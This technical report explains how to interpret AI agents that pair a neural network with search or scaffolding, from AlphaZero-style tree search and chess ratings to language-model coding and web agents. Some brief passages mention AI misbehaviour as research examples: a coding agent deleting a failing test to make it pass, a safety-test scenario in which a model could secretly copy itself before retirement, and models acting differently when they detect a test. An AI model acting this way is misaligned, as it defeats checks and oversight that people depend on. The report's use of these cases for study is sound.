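# Explaining AI agents that combine a neural network with search or scaffolding

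## The network, the code around it, and what it means to explain a decision

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by choosing actions, such as moves in a game, steps in a proof, or commands on a computer. Most capable agents contain a neural network, a mathematical function whose many adjustable numbers come from training on data. Ordinary code around the network determines when it runs and on what input, and turns its outputs into an action.

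The field of interpretability studies how neural networks compute their outputs, and nearly all of its methods apply to the network alone. But people usually want to understand something the agent did. Whether explaining the network also explains the agent's action depends on what the surrounding code does with the network's outputs, which varies greatly between agents.

In this report, the *network* is the trained neural network alone, also called *the model* when it is a language model. The *controller* is the code around the network, and the *agent* is the two acting together. In a language-model agent, the controller is called the *scaffold* or *harness* and includes prompts, tools, memory, retries and stopping rules. A *forward pass* is one run of the network from an input to an output.

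### A chess engine, a best-of-16 answer and a coding agent

In a chess engine in the style of AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 game-playing program, the network takes a position and returns an estimate of how good it is, along with a probability for each legal move, called the move's prior. The controller runs a tree search rather than just playing the move with the highest prior. It explores possible continuations, calls the network on the positions it reaches, and plays the move it examined most. Choosing one move can take thousands of forward passes, nearly all on positions that never occur in the game.

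A language model might answer a mathematics question sixteen times, with some randomness in its choice of words, before a selector picks one answer for the user. The selector might be a vote, a test, or a reward model, which is a second network that scores answers. The language model wrote every word of the chosen answer, but the selector chose it, and the model may seldom give that answer on a single try.

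A coding agent works in a loop. The scaffold assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools. The model outputs text that contains a command. The scaffold extracts the command, runs it in a terminal, appends the terminal's output to the prompt and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model's output signals that the work is finished or the scaffold reaches a step limit. A language model needs one forward pass for every token (a word or piece of a word) it generates, so a session of fifty commands can involve tens of thousands of passes, with later passes processing text that earlier passes and the terminal produced.

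The gap between model and agent already matters for safety testing. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, criticise tests that describe a scenario to a bare language model and treat its reply as evidence about agents. They argue that a scaffold changes the model's inputs, its possible outputs, its interaction with an environment and its internal processing. In the questionnaire version of their invented example, the model is told that the company will retire it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then asked whether it will. The agent version is a raw workspace with colleagues arranging lunch, a fire-safety policy, a file browser open at a deployment folder, an email that mentions the new model version in passing, and nothing stating that there is a decision to make.

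### What interpretability researchers do to a network

Programmers can read the controller because they wrote it, but the network learns its procedure during training. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms that result. Researchers have to recover those mechanisms by experiment.

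They work on the network's activations, the numbers that each layer computes on the way from input to output. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, every layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream. Because this total has the same format throughout the network, researchers can read, copy or alter it at any layer.

A *probe* tests whether the activations contain particular information. The researcher runs the network on many labelled inputs, records the activations at one layer, and trains a small predictor, often a single linear formula, to recover the label. For a chess network, the label might be whether a certain square is under attack. A probe that succeeds on fresh positions shows that the information is there in an accessible form, but not that the network uses it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeat this caution in *Locate, Steer, and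 Improve*, a survey of these methods. Researchers therefore tend to follow a probe with an experiment that changes something.

*Activation patching* is an experiment that copies an activation from one run of a network into another. For example, a researcher runs the prompt "the capital of Italy is" and saves one activation, then runs "the capital of France is" and overwrites the matching activation with the saved one. If the output shifts from "Paris" towards "Rome", that activation carries some of the difference between the two prompts. The measured effect is the probability of "Rome" with the patch minus its probability without it. Sharkey and colleagues note that because both prompts call for a city, the patch gives no information about how the network came to name a city at all.

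One variant of activation patching damages the input first. Meng and colleagues (2022), whose procedure Zhang and colleagues describe, added noise to the words "Space Needle" so that the model no longer completed a sentence with "Seattle". They then restored the original activations one place at a time to see which brought the answer back. The places that mattered most were early feed-forward layers at the landmark's name, which retrieved the fact, and later attention layers at the end of the sentence, which moved it to where the model used it. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) lists authors who use "activation patching" for almost any change to an activation, but here it means replacing an activation with one from another input.

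*Ablation* removes a component by setting its output to zero or to an average, then measures what gets worse. The *logit lens* applies the network's final output step to the residual stream at an earlier layer, which gives a rough picture of the word or move the network ranks highest at that stage. It shows only that layer's direct effect, and later layers may still transform or cancel the same activations.

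*Steering* adds a chosen direction to the activations during a run to push behaviour one way. It can work with very little understanding of the network. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind recalled a project on models that behave differently when they appear to recognise a test. He said that a direction computed by subtracting the activations on one prompt from those on another had worked, while ambitious reverse engineering had been no use.

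### Three questions that "explain the agent" can mean

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to make a failing test pass, and the agent deletes the test.

The user will ask why the agent did that instead of repairing the code. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) frames this question for agents as why this action now, given the memory, retrieved evidence, tools and past observations at that step. An answer has to include what else the agent could have done. Finding the step where a run went wrong explains less. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) criticises existing research for concentrating on it, because the location of an error does not show what drove the agent to the action.

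A researcher may care less about this one deletion than about how the model handles tests in general. Sharkey and colleagues trace mechanistic interpretability to this interest in how a network solves a whole class of problems, and distinguish it from the older effort to explain single decisions. Finding a shared mechanism is useful because it also applies to cases nobody has examined yet.

The company that is about to release the agent wants to predict what it will do, such as whether it will delete tests in other people's repositories. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal.

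One can easily have one of these answers without the others. A complete record of a chess search can explain one move but not help with the next game. A tally of a thousand past runs may predict quite well how often an agent deletes tests without revealing the mechanism behind the deletions.

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether tools that read a model's activations help predict its behaviour. An automated pipeline found odd behaviours in ordinary transcripts, edited the prompts, sampled the model again and measured how often each behaviour still appeared. A separate language model predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour, either from the transcript alone or with access to one of three activation-reading tools. None of the tools improved the predictions, even though the target model had no elaborate controller around it. Their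 output usually mentioned the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, which were both already visible in the transcript, but almost never stated that one caused the other. Most of the behaviours were simple, such as a coding slip caused by misleading parameter names, so the tools may do better on subtler ones.

### Two views of the surrounding code

One view, which this report calls the readable-code view, holds that the network is the only part of the agent that needs explaining. The controller is source code, so anyone can read it, run it line by line and log every value that passes through it. Given the network's outputs, a chess search with a fixed random seed always returns the same move. On this view, once researchers understand how the network produces those outputs, only routine tracing of the code remains.

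It has some support from people who stress the difference between models and agents. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young criticise only behavioural tests, and expect that their main points do not apply to methods that examine a system's internals. This makes sense, because a questionnaire samples the model on the wrong inputs, but a correctly described mechanism inside the network should operate whether the input comes from a questionnaire or a scaffold. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, also accept that existing methods still work on an agent's individual components.

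But Zhu and colleagues defend a whole-system view, on which explanations of components do not add up to an explanation of the agent. A mistaken observation at one step may do no visible harm at first, then narrow the reasoning two steps later, influence a choice of tool two steps after that, and lead to a failed command at the seventh step. Good local explanations of every step can still leave the failure of the run unexplained. The explanations also take different forms, such as important pixels, attention weights and execution logs, and there is no agreed way to convert one into another.

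The same is true of the chess engine, whose code is cleaner. Its move depends on thousands of forward passes on positions that no person has looked at, and on the rule that the engine plays the move it examined most. The network's weights contain neither that rule nor the outside world. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues point out in *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents* that a web agent can perform identical internal computations before and after a website changes but get different results, because the site responds differently.

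As defenders of the readable-code view can point out, the controller logs every input, so researchers can in principle collect the positions the network evaluated and run their experiments on them. But this can take a lot of compute. If an engine makes 10,000 forward passes for a move, testing 1,000 components in each pass requires ten million interventions, and the researcher must rerun the search after each one to learn whether the move changes. Inside a network, gradients can quickly estimate the effects of many interventions at once. This method doesn't extend to a rule that picks the most-examined move, because the rule has no smooth gradient.

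The disagreement is mostly about what counts as an explanation, since both sides can agree that the controller is transparent. On the readable-code view, "these outputs, fed through this rule" is a complete explanation. That may be enough for someone who wants to understand the general mechanism. But someone who wants to know why the engine gave up a rook gets a calculation that no person can carry out, when the answer lies in a few lines of play somewhere in the search tree. The readable-code view also assumes that the controller is all readable code, which is often false. When the selector is a reward model, or the coding agent calls a second language model to review its work, part of the controller is itself a neural network.

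### Three tests for locating the deciding computation

Experiments can narrow this dispute for a particular agent. Three recur in the research, and each takes a technique that interpretability researchers use on networks and applies it to the whole agent.

Researchers can test whether an action depended on one part of the system by removing that part. For example, they can switch off the search and let the engine play the move with the highest prior, or take away the coding agent's memory. If the action stays the same, the missing part was not necessary for it. A different action shows that the part mattered, but this result needs careful interpretation because the remaining parts may be working under conditions they were not trained or designed for.

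An investigator can *replace a part* of the system, either by keeping the scaffold and substituting another model, or by keeping the sixteen answers and substituting a majority vote for the reward model. Removing a part can cripple the system, and replacing it avoids this problem. Replacement also shows what one selector contributed relative to another.

One method is to *intervene inside the network, by patching or steering, and observe the agent's final action*. Researchers normally measure how such an intervention changes the probability of the network's next word or move, but here the controller finishes running first. A patch may halve the prior of a move without changing the engine's choice, because the search finds the move anyway.

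In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) tried interventions of this kind on an agent that browses live websites. Their controller lists the actions available on a page and prompts a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to choose one. Of 2,071 recorded actions, 32.6% were not on the list. For example, when asked to find a used Tesla on a car dealer's site, the model tried to type into a search box that the list did not contain.

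A probe on the last token of the prompt predicted these inventions before the model had written anything, with a score of 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Steering along a direction taken from a similar probe, placed at the point where the model begins to specify a page element, removed up to 85% of the inventions and spoiled 7% of the valid actions. This passes the third test, because a change inside the network altered what the agent did, but it falls well short of an explanation. Both the probe and the steering became much less effective when the researchers changed the text format of the action list, so the direction partly reflected the prompt's layout, which belongs to the scaffold. Adjusting specific attention heads and feed-forward layers repaired at most 8.9% of the inventions.

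The scaffold's memory also made it harder to measure the model's reliance on the action list by damaging the list. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same page element before, so the model could recover it from the history of actions in the prompt. Damaging only the list would then change little, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the list did not matter. Deleting the chosen action from the list produced an invention in only 38% of cases, and after a single step the altered run had diverged too far from the original to compare the two. The experiment covers one small model and one type of error, but its difficulties come from features that most agents share, namely a prompt that grows with every step and an environment that responds to the agent's actions.

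### Why credit cannot always be divided

Removing parts one at a time can also show that an action depended on two of them. Suppose an engine plays a sacrifice because its network gave the move a reasonably high prior probability and its search confirmed that the attack works. Without the search, the engine plays something safer. If the network gives the sacrifice almost no prior probability, the search never looks at it. Both parts were necessary, so there is no obvious way to say what share of the move belongs to each.

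The same thing happens with scores. Suppose a weak and a strong model each work in a poor and a good scaffold, with these invented results on a test out of 100:

| | Poor scaffold | Good scaffold | Gain from scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 20 | 25 | 5 |
| Strong model | 30 | 70 | 40 |
| Gain from model | 10 | 45 | |

The good scaffold adds 5 points with the weak model and 40 with the strong one. The best combination scores 50 points higher than the worst. Improving the scaffold alone adds 5 of those points and improving the model alone adds 10. The other 35 appear only when both are improved, an effect statisticians call an interaction.

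The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing the proceeds of joint work, can still divide the gain. It averages what each improvement adds over every possible order of adding them. The scaffold adds 5 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its value is (5 + 40) / 2 = 22.5. The model's value is (10 + 45) / 2 = 27.5. The two values sum to the full 50 points, with each part credited with its solo gain plus half of the remaining 35. This is a reasonable convention for sharing money, but it doesn't describe either row of the table, where installing the good scaffold adds 5 or 40 points, not 22.5.

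*Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) applies the Shapley value to the planning, reasoning and action modules of language-model agents. Zhu and colleagues object that the calculation requires a meaningful score for every subset of parts, and that in a pipeline most subsets fail. For example, if an agent scores 0 with neither its network nor its controller, 0 with either one alone and 70 with both, the Shapley value assigns 35 to each, whatever the network computes and however trivial the controller is. Comparing better and worse versions of a part, as in the table, avoids this problem, but the effect of changing one part still depends on the other parts.

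In real agents, the effect of a scaffolding step can even reverse when the network changes. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) reports a comparison in which a self-evaluation step was added to a question-answering agent with tools. On a scale from 0 to 1, the step lowered the agent's score by 0.072 with an 8-billion-parameter model and raised it by 0.072 with a 70-billion-parameter one. Those figures come from single runs, and over ten runs the small model's loss was nearer 0.040. Taken at face value, the single-run figures give the self-evaluation step a Shapley value of exactly zero, although it changed the score of both agents.

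## How tree search turns a network's outputs into a move

AlphaZero and the engines modelled on it use Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree from the current position, called the root. One part of the network, the policy head, produces the priors. Another part, the value head, estimates the value of the position as a number from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win for the player to move.

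The name "Monte Carlo" comes from older programs that evaluated a position by playing the game out with random moves. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that AlphaZero generalises, dropped these playouts. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe a search that relies on the value head alone to evaluate positions.

### One pass of the search

Each pass has four steps.

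1. *Selection.* Starting at the root, the controller computes a score for every legal move and follows the move with the highest score. It repeats this at each position until it reaches one that is not yet in the tree.
2. *Expansion.* The controller adds the new position to the tree and opens a record for each of its legal moves, with a visit count of zero.
3. *Evaluation.* One forward pass supplies the priors of those moves and the value of the position. If the game has ended there, the rules supply the result instead.
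4. *Backup.* The controller returns along the path to the root. It adds one visit to every move on the path and includes the new value in that move's average. The sign flips at each level, because a position that is good for one player is bad for the other.

Suppose a move has four visits and an average value of 0.20, and a fifth pass through it ends in a position worth −0.30 to the player choosing the move. The new average is 0.20 + (−0.30 − 0.20)/5 = 0.10. The move now scores lower, so the next pass may try a different move.

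Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, describes a typical case in which the network assigns the highest prior to a move that wins a pawn. The search then reaches a dangerous reply to that move. This lowers the average value of the pawn capture, so later visits go to a safer move.

After the last pass, the engine plays the root move with the most visits rather than the one with the highest average, because a move visited only once may have a high average because of a single mistaken evaluation. AlphaZero used 800 passes per move in training. Some engines keep part of the tree after each move. Braun's engine keeps 60% of the relevant visits, so some of the evidence behind a move can come from the search for the previous one.

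### The selection rule

The score in the selection step comes from a formula called PUCT:

score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Here *a* is a legal move, Q(a) is its average value so far, P(a) is its prior and n(a) is its visit count. N is the total number of visits to all moves in that position, and c is a constant that the programmers choose.

The first term steers the search towards moves that have gone well. The second is a bonus proportional to the prior, so a move with a prior of 0.4 starts with twice the bonus of a move with 0.2. Each visit to a move shrinks its bonus by increasing the denominator, 1 + n(a), while visits to other moves raise it by increasing √N. A rarely visited move therefore gains on the others until the search tries it. A larger c gives the prior more weight relative to the values. Braun sets c to 1.5. In some versions, including the one given in *Particle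 Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, de Vries and colleagues, 2026), c grows slowly with the number of visits.

PUCT adapts an older rule, UCT, but has a weaker theoretical basis. UCT comes with a proof that the search converges on the best move. Weichart (2025) writes in *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* that researchers generally assume PUCT's designers found its form by experiment. UCT has no prior, and its bonus is c · √(log N / (1 + n(a))). When 1 + n(a) grows fourfold and N stays the same, this bonus halves, while PUCT's drops to a quarter.

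### How the policy head learns from the search

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, with a search before every move. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained the network to minimise a loss with two main parts:

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a)

The first part compares the value head's estimate v with the final result z of the game, which is −1, 0 or +1. The second compares the policy head's probabilities p with π, the share of visits that each move received in the search. This part is smallest when the two distributions are equal, so the policy head learns to predict how a search from this position would distribute its visits. Better priors make the next search more efficient, and that search's visit counts become the next targets. A third term keeps the network's weights small.

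During training, the engine adds random noise to the priors at the root and picks each move with probability proportional to its visits, so that games vary. In matches, it plays the most visited move.

Visit counts were a natural training target, and training on them has worked extremely well in practice. However, Oren and colleagues point out that it does not guarantee a better policy, and for several years nobody had a good explanation of what the counts represented.

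### What the visit counts approximate

Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, supplied one. They showed that the visit shares at a position approximate the solution of a well-defined problem, which is to find the probabilities y(a) that maximise

Σ y(a) · Q(a) − λ · KL(P, y)

The sum is the value to expect from choosing moves with probabilities y. The second term is a penalty for leaving the prior. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P(a) · log(P(a)/y(a)), which is zero when y equals the prior and grows as the two move apart. The weight of the penalty is

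λ = c · √N / (N + number of legal moves)

Once the visits outnumber the legal moves, λ falls roughly as 1/√N. Searching four times as long about halves the penalty, so the solution can move further from the prior towards the moves with the highest values.

The solution has a closed form:

y(a) = λ · P(a) / (α − Q(a))

The number α is the value that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, interpret it as the PUCT score that all the moves end up sharing. A move's PUCT score is Q(a) + λ · P(a)/y(a), where y(a) is the move's share of the visits, counting one extra visit for every move. The search always visits the move with the highest score, and the visit lowers that score, so over time the scores approach the same value. Setting them all equal to α and solving for y(a) gives the closed form.

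A move with a positive prior always keeps a share above zero, because a share of zero would make the penalty infinite. Frankston and Howard give the example of two slot machines that pay out with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The search keeps visiting the worse machine, but the fraction of visits that machine receives shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

Grill and colleagues prove that if the solution stayed fixed during the search, each move's visit share would differ from it by at most (number of moves − 1)/(number of moves + N), where N is the number of visits. With 30 legal moves and 800 visits, the limit is 29/830, or about 0.035. The gap can be large with very few visits, partly because five visits, for example, can only produce shares in steps of a fifth.

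In experiments that fit this, they replaced the visit shares with the exact solution in a scaled-down MuZero, a successor of AlphaZero that searches in a learned model of the game. On the Atari game Ms Pacman, the modified version scored much higher with 5 passes per move, mainly because the exact solution was a better training target. From about 24 passes, the two versions performed comparably.

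### A worked example with two moves

In an example position with two legal moves and c = 1.5, the first move has a prior of 0.8 and a value of 0.0, and the second has a prior of 0.2 and a value of 0.3. The closed form gives the first move's share of the visits, and the last column shows what that share would be if both priors were 0.5.

| Visits | λ | Favourite's share | Share with equal priors |
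|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.395 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| 32 | 0.250 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 0.147 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.047 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

After 10 visits the engine would play the favourite, and after 100 it would play the other move. The choice flips near 32 visits.

Running PUCT by hand with these values gives results that match the table. The favourite gets 34 of the first 100 visits and its rival gets 66. The favourite's score is then 0 + 1.5 · 0.8 · 10/35 = 0.343, and the rival's is 0.3 + 1.5 · 0.2 · 10/67 = 0.345. The scores are nearly equal, as Frankston and Howard's reading of α predicts, and the next visit goes to the rival.

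The search stops at the 34–66 split because moving further would add more to the penalty than to the expected value. Keeping the prior's 80–20 split would give an expected value of 0.06 with no penalty. At 34–66, the expected value is 0.20 and the penalty is 0.07, leaving 0.13. At 10–90, the expected value would rise to 0.27 but the penalty would rise to 0.20, leaving 0.07.

The number of visits needed for the flip depends on the priors and the gap between the moves' values. With a gap of 0.05 instead of 0.3, it would take about 1,290 visits. With the original gap but priors of 0.99 and 0.01, it would take about 92. So no fixed number of visits makes the prior unimportant. A short search can overturn a strong prior when the other move is clearly better, while a much longer one may still keep a weak preference between two nearly equal moves.

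The example greatly simplifies a real search by holding the values fixed at 0.0 and 0.3. In a real search, each value is an average that changes with every visit. A move may look good for 200 visits until the search finds a refutation, and its average then falls slowly because it still includes the earlier, favourable evaluations. The preferred move can therefore change more than once. Using the same network for both searches, Braun found that the best move after 600 visits matched the best move after 10,000 in only 72.4% of positions.

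The example also assumes that the engine knows both values from the start, whereas a real search learns a move's value only by visiting it. Programmers therefore have to choose a provisional value for unvisited moves. Frankston and Howard use zero, while Braun uses somewhat less than the value of the position before the move. The search can take a long time to first visit a move with a low prior. Suppose a move has a prior of 0.001 and a provisional value 0.1 below that of a favourite holding nearly all the rest of the prior. With c = 1.5, PUCT first tries the move after about 6,300 visits, and until then its true value has no effect on the search. Grill and colleagues list this delay among the weaknesses of learning from visit counts, since the training target improves only for moves that the search has tried.

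### What the forward pass on the current position explains

Most interpretability experiments on a game-playing network would start with the forward pass on the current position. In an engine with search, this pass affects the move mainly through the priors at the root. The value head also estimates the value of the current position, but in the procedure that Frankston and Howard write out, this estimate does not affect the choice of move, because the first pass ends at the root and there is no path along which to back the estimate up. In Braun's engine, the estimate has a small effect because it helps set the provisional values of unvisited moves.

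The table shows that the root priors have less influence as the number of visits grows. Replacing 0.8 and 0.2 with equal priors changes the favourite's share by 0.29 after 10 visits, 0.15 after 100 and 0.05 after 1,000, and it changes the move played only at 10 visits. Fully explaining why the policy head returned 0.8 would therefore identify a decisive cause of the move in the short search but only a minor one in the long search.

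As the influence of the root priors fades, evaluations deeper in the tree increasingly determine the choice of move. With 66 visits, the rival's value is an average of 66 numbers, usually the value head's estimates for 66 different positions, one right after the move and the rest further ahead.

Because the value is a plain average, an engineer can list the exact weight of each evaluation, here 1/66. This supports the readable-code view that the controller needs only routine tracing. But the list doesn't show how changing an evaluation would affect the rest of the search. Changing one evaluation by 0.5 directly moves the average by less than 0.01, but it also changes the scores that guide the next pass. Later passes may then visit different positions and change the final average by much more. An engineer would have to rerun the search to find out.

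The policy head still matters after the root priors fade, because PUCT applies at every position in the tree. Positions near the ends of branches have had only a few visits, so their priors still largely determine which replies the search considers. Those priors therefore help determine which positions' values reach the root. After a long search, the policy head's influence comes from thousands of forward passes on other positions, which an explanation of the pass on the current position leaves out.

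There is still a reasonable case for studying the root pass, because the policy head learned from visit counts, and its priors already contain much of what earlier searches found in similar positions. In the worked example, a search of 100 visits would give a training target of 0.34 for the favourite. If the network learned this perfectly, the next search of 100 visits would start from a prior of 0.34 and end with a share of 0.12, the same share that 1,000 visits would give from the old prior.

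For this reason the prior will often predict the engine's move well, even after a long search. Someone who only wants to predict ordinary moves may learn a lot from the policy head. But a good prediction doesn't show that the prior caused the move, because the search might have chosen the same move from equal priors. When the search chooses a different move from the one the prior favors, the reason lies further down the tree, and these are often the moves that people most want explained.

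### How alpha-beta engines differ

Stockfish, the open-source engine that AlphaZero played against in 2017, uses a different method called alpha-beta search. It works back from the ends of the lines it has examined, following the minimax rule, which assumes that each player will choose the best available move. Each move is valued by the position that follows the opponent's strongest reply, so the root's value comes from a single position at the end of one line.

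Alpha-beta saves work by skipping branches that cannot affect the result. Suppose White already has a move that keeps the game level, and the engine finds that another move lets Black win White's queen for nothing. The engine can reject that second move without examining Black's other replies, since they could only make the move worse for White. Stockfish also uses many rules of thumb to search promising lines more deeply and unpromising ones less. These rules serve much the same purpose as AlphaZero's policy head, but programmers wrote them and can read them.

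MCTS and minimax also handle evaluation errors differently. Silver and colleagues argue that a neural network's errors tend to cancel when MCTS averages over a large subtree, while minimax passes the largest errors up to the root. If the evaluations of three replies are 0.3, 0.3 and a mistaken −0.6, their average is 0.0 but their minimum is −0.6. Errors cancel only if they are largely independent, and Oren and colleagues warn that this isn't guaranteed with a neural network, whose evaluations may be biased and correlated. If the value head misjudges a certain kind of fortress, it may do so in every position of the subtree, and averaging won't remove the error.

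In 2017 Stockfish evaluated positions with a formula built from handcrafted features such as material and king safety. It searched 70 million positions a second, compared with 80,000 for AlphaZero. The developers have since replaced the formula with a small neural network that runs quickly on an ordinary processor. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that the network assigns a value to a position, which the alpha-beta search uses to find the move. The engine kept both kinds of evaluation until Stockfish 16.1 removed the handcrafted one.

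Stockfish's network has no policy head, so there is no prior at the root whose influence could fade. Understanding the network would explain how Stockfish scores a position, but the search code determines which positions it scores. The move can still be easier to explain than one chosen by MCTS, because an analyst can follow the best line to its final position and ask why the network gave that position its score. Showing why the alternatives were worse is harder, because that evidence is spread over millions of branches, some of which the rules of thumb cut short.

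Chess engines that combine a neural network with search remain very strong. Stockfish consistently takes first place in engine championships, according to its team's 2026 announcement of version 19. The team trained its current network on hundreds of billions of positions, after rescoring them with a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine in the style of AlphaZero.

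## What game-playing agents lose when search is removed

The most direct way to measure what search contributes is to switch it off and let the network choose the move alone. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues did this with AlphaGo Zero in 2017. The program's Elo rating was 5,185 with tree search and 3,055 when it played the move to which the network gave the highest prior probability.

Elo ratings predict results. If a player's rating is D points below the opponent's, its expected score per game is

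1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A gap of 200 points gives 0.24, and a gap of 400 gives 0.09. At AlphaGo Zero's gap of 2,130 points, the raw network could expect about one point in 211,000 games. That number is an extrapolation, because the ratings link the two players through opponents of intermediate strength. The raw network was still a strong player. AlphaGo Fan, the version that used search to beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, had a rating only 89 points higher.

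### Why a rating gap is not a share of the reasoning

The ratio of two Elo ratings does not measure how much of the agent's skill the network supplies, because Elo predictions depend only on differences between ratings and the scale has no natural zero. Dividing the network's rating of 3,055 by the full agent's 5,185 gives 59%, but adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would raise that figure to 66% without changing any prediction.

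The gap also depends on how long the search runs. Braun tested one trained chess network at five settings against a version of Stockfish that could examine only a fixed number of positions.

| Search passes per move | Rating | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

The network's weights are the same in every row, but search adds either 798 or 1,593 points, depending on a number the user chooses.

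Search can also widen the gap between two networks. Braun trained a small network to imitate the predictions of a larger one. The small network trailed the larger one by 176 points when both made 25 passes per move, and by 258 points when both made 250. Deeper search helped the larger network more here, though one might have expected it to make up for the smaller network's mistakes.

### Chess networks that play alone

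AlphaGo Zero's network was trained to guide a search, so playing without one is a task it wasn't trained for. Researchers can instead train a network to play alone. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million human chess games from Lichess and ran Stockfish 16 for 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position. This produced about 15 billion estimates of winning chances, which they trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to predict. Their agent runs the network once for each legal move and plays the move with the best predicted chances.

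The agent earned a blitz rating of 2,895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level there, but only 2,299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for the gap: people resign lost games while programs play on, the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and programs punish the agent's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) avoids calling such networks "grandmaster" because the evidence comes from fast online games and nobody has tested them at classical time controls.

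The searchless agent's network received only the current position as input, so it could not detect when a move would repeat a position for the third time and allow a draw. Its training targets gave every forced win a value of 100%, so in a won position the agent could switch between several winning plans without completing any of them. The researchers added code for both problems. When the network rated its five best moves above 99%, Stockfish, which uses search, checked the position and chose among them, so the agent still relied on search to finish won games.

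"Searchless" describes two kinds of agent. One plays the move with the highest prior, which takes one forward pass. The other evaluates the result of every legal move, which takes about 30 passes and is a search one move deep, run by the controller. Ruoss and colleagues rated both kinds for AlphaZero and Leela. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) did the same for Leela-CF, a newer transformer with 191 million parameters trained on Leela's games against itself.

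| Network | Highest prior | Best value after one move | 400 search passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela, older network | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Leela-CF | 2,374 | 2,466 | not rated |

The Leela-CF ratings come from a separate tournament, which Monroe and colleagues put on the same scale by fixing the rating of Ruoss and colleagues' transformer at 2,299. With that caveat, Leela-CF looking one move ahead, which takes a few dozen forward passes, plays about as well as AlphaZero did with 400. The reduction comes from better training and a better architecture.

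Agents that play without search are still much weaker than full engines. Stockfish 16 had a rating of 2,935 in Ruoss and colleagues' tournament when given 1.5 seconds per position. The best searchless version of Leela-CF has an expected score of about 6 points in 100 games against it, and engines in serious matches often search for longer.

Leela-CF is strongest inside the full engine, where replacing an older convolutional network with it added just over 100 rating points. Versions of Leela with this kind of transformer beat Stockfish in several online tournaments. Without search, when each network played the move with its highest prior, the same replacement added 278 points. Search therefore narrowed the difference between these two networks, whereas it widened the difference between Braun's. The narrowing may occur because Leela's search finds many of the moves that the older network underrates.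 Strong engines also draw many of their games, which compresses the ratings.

### Why copying a search has limits

Leela-CF learned its priors from the visit counts of earlier searches. Miłosz and colleagues argue that visit counts are a poor training target for a network that will play without search. The counts are spread over several promising moves, but a network playing without search has to rank the best move first. The training positions also come from games played by an agent that searched, and a weaker player without search reaches different positions.

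To correct this, they trained the network further on games it played against itself without search. The best version gained only about 17 points in playing strength after about 2,000 training steps. Another version, trained only on puzzles, improved from 93.9% to 96.8% on a large set of test puzzles, but its playing strength fell by 258 points. Puzzle scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a network plays whole games.

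Forced checkmates show more clearly what the network misses in a single pass. The original network solved 99.9% of mates in one, 92.6% of mates in three and 58.0% of mates in five. To solve a puzzle, it had to choose a move that preserved the mate at every step, using a new forward pass each time. In 71% of failures, the network ranked the correct move second. A short tree search would soon try the move with the second-highest prior, so it would have a good chance of correcting these mistakes.

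### Unfamiliar positions

Search works out the consequences of moves from the rules, which apply equally to strange positions. A network playing without search has to extend what it learned from ordinary games. *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) tested how well this works. A 270-million-parameter transformer was trained to imitate Stockfish's preferred moves on data that excluded positions with unusual material, such as three white queens.

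The network had learned the rules well. It chose a legal move in about 97% of positions with extra pieces, although the controller didn't restrict it to legal moves. Its strategy adapted less well. In tournaments against five deliberately weakened versions of Stockfish, it came third of six in ordinary chess and fifth in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row. In Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, it played against a relative of Stockfish built for chess variants and came last.

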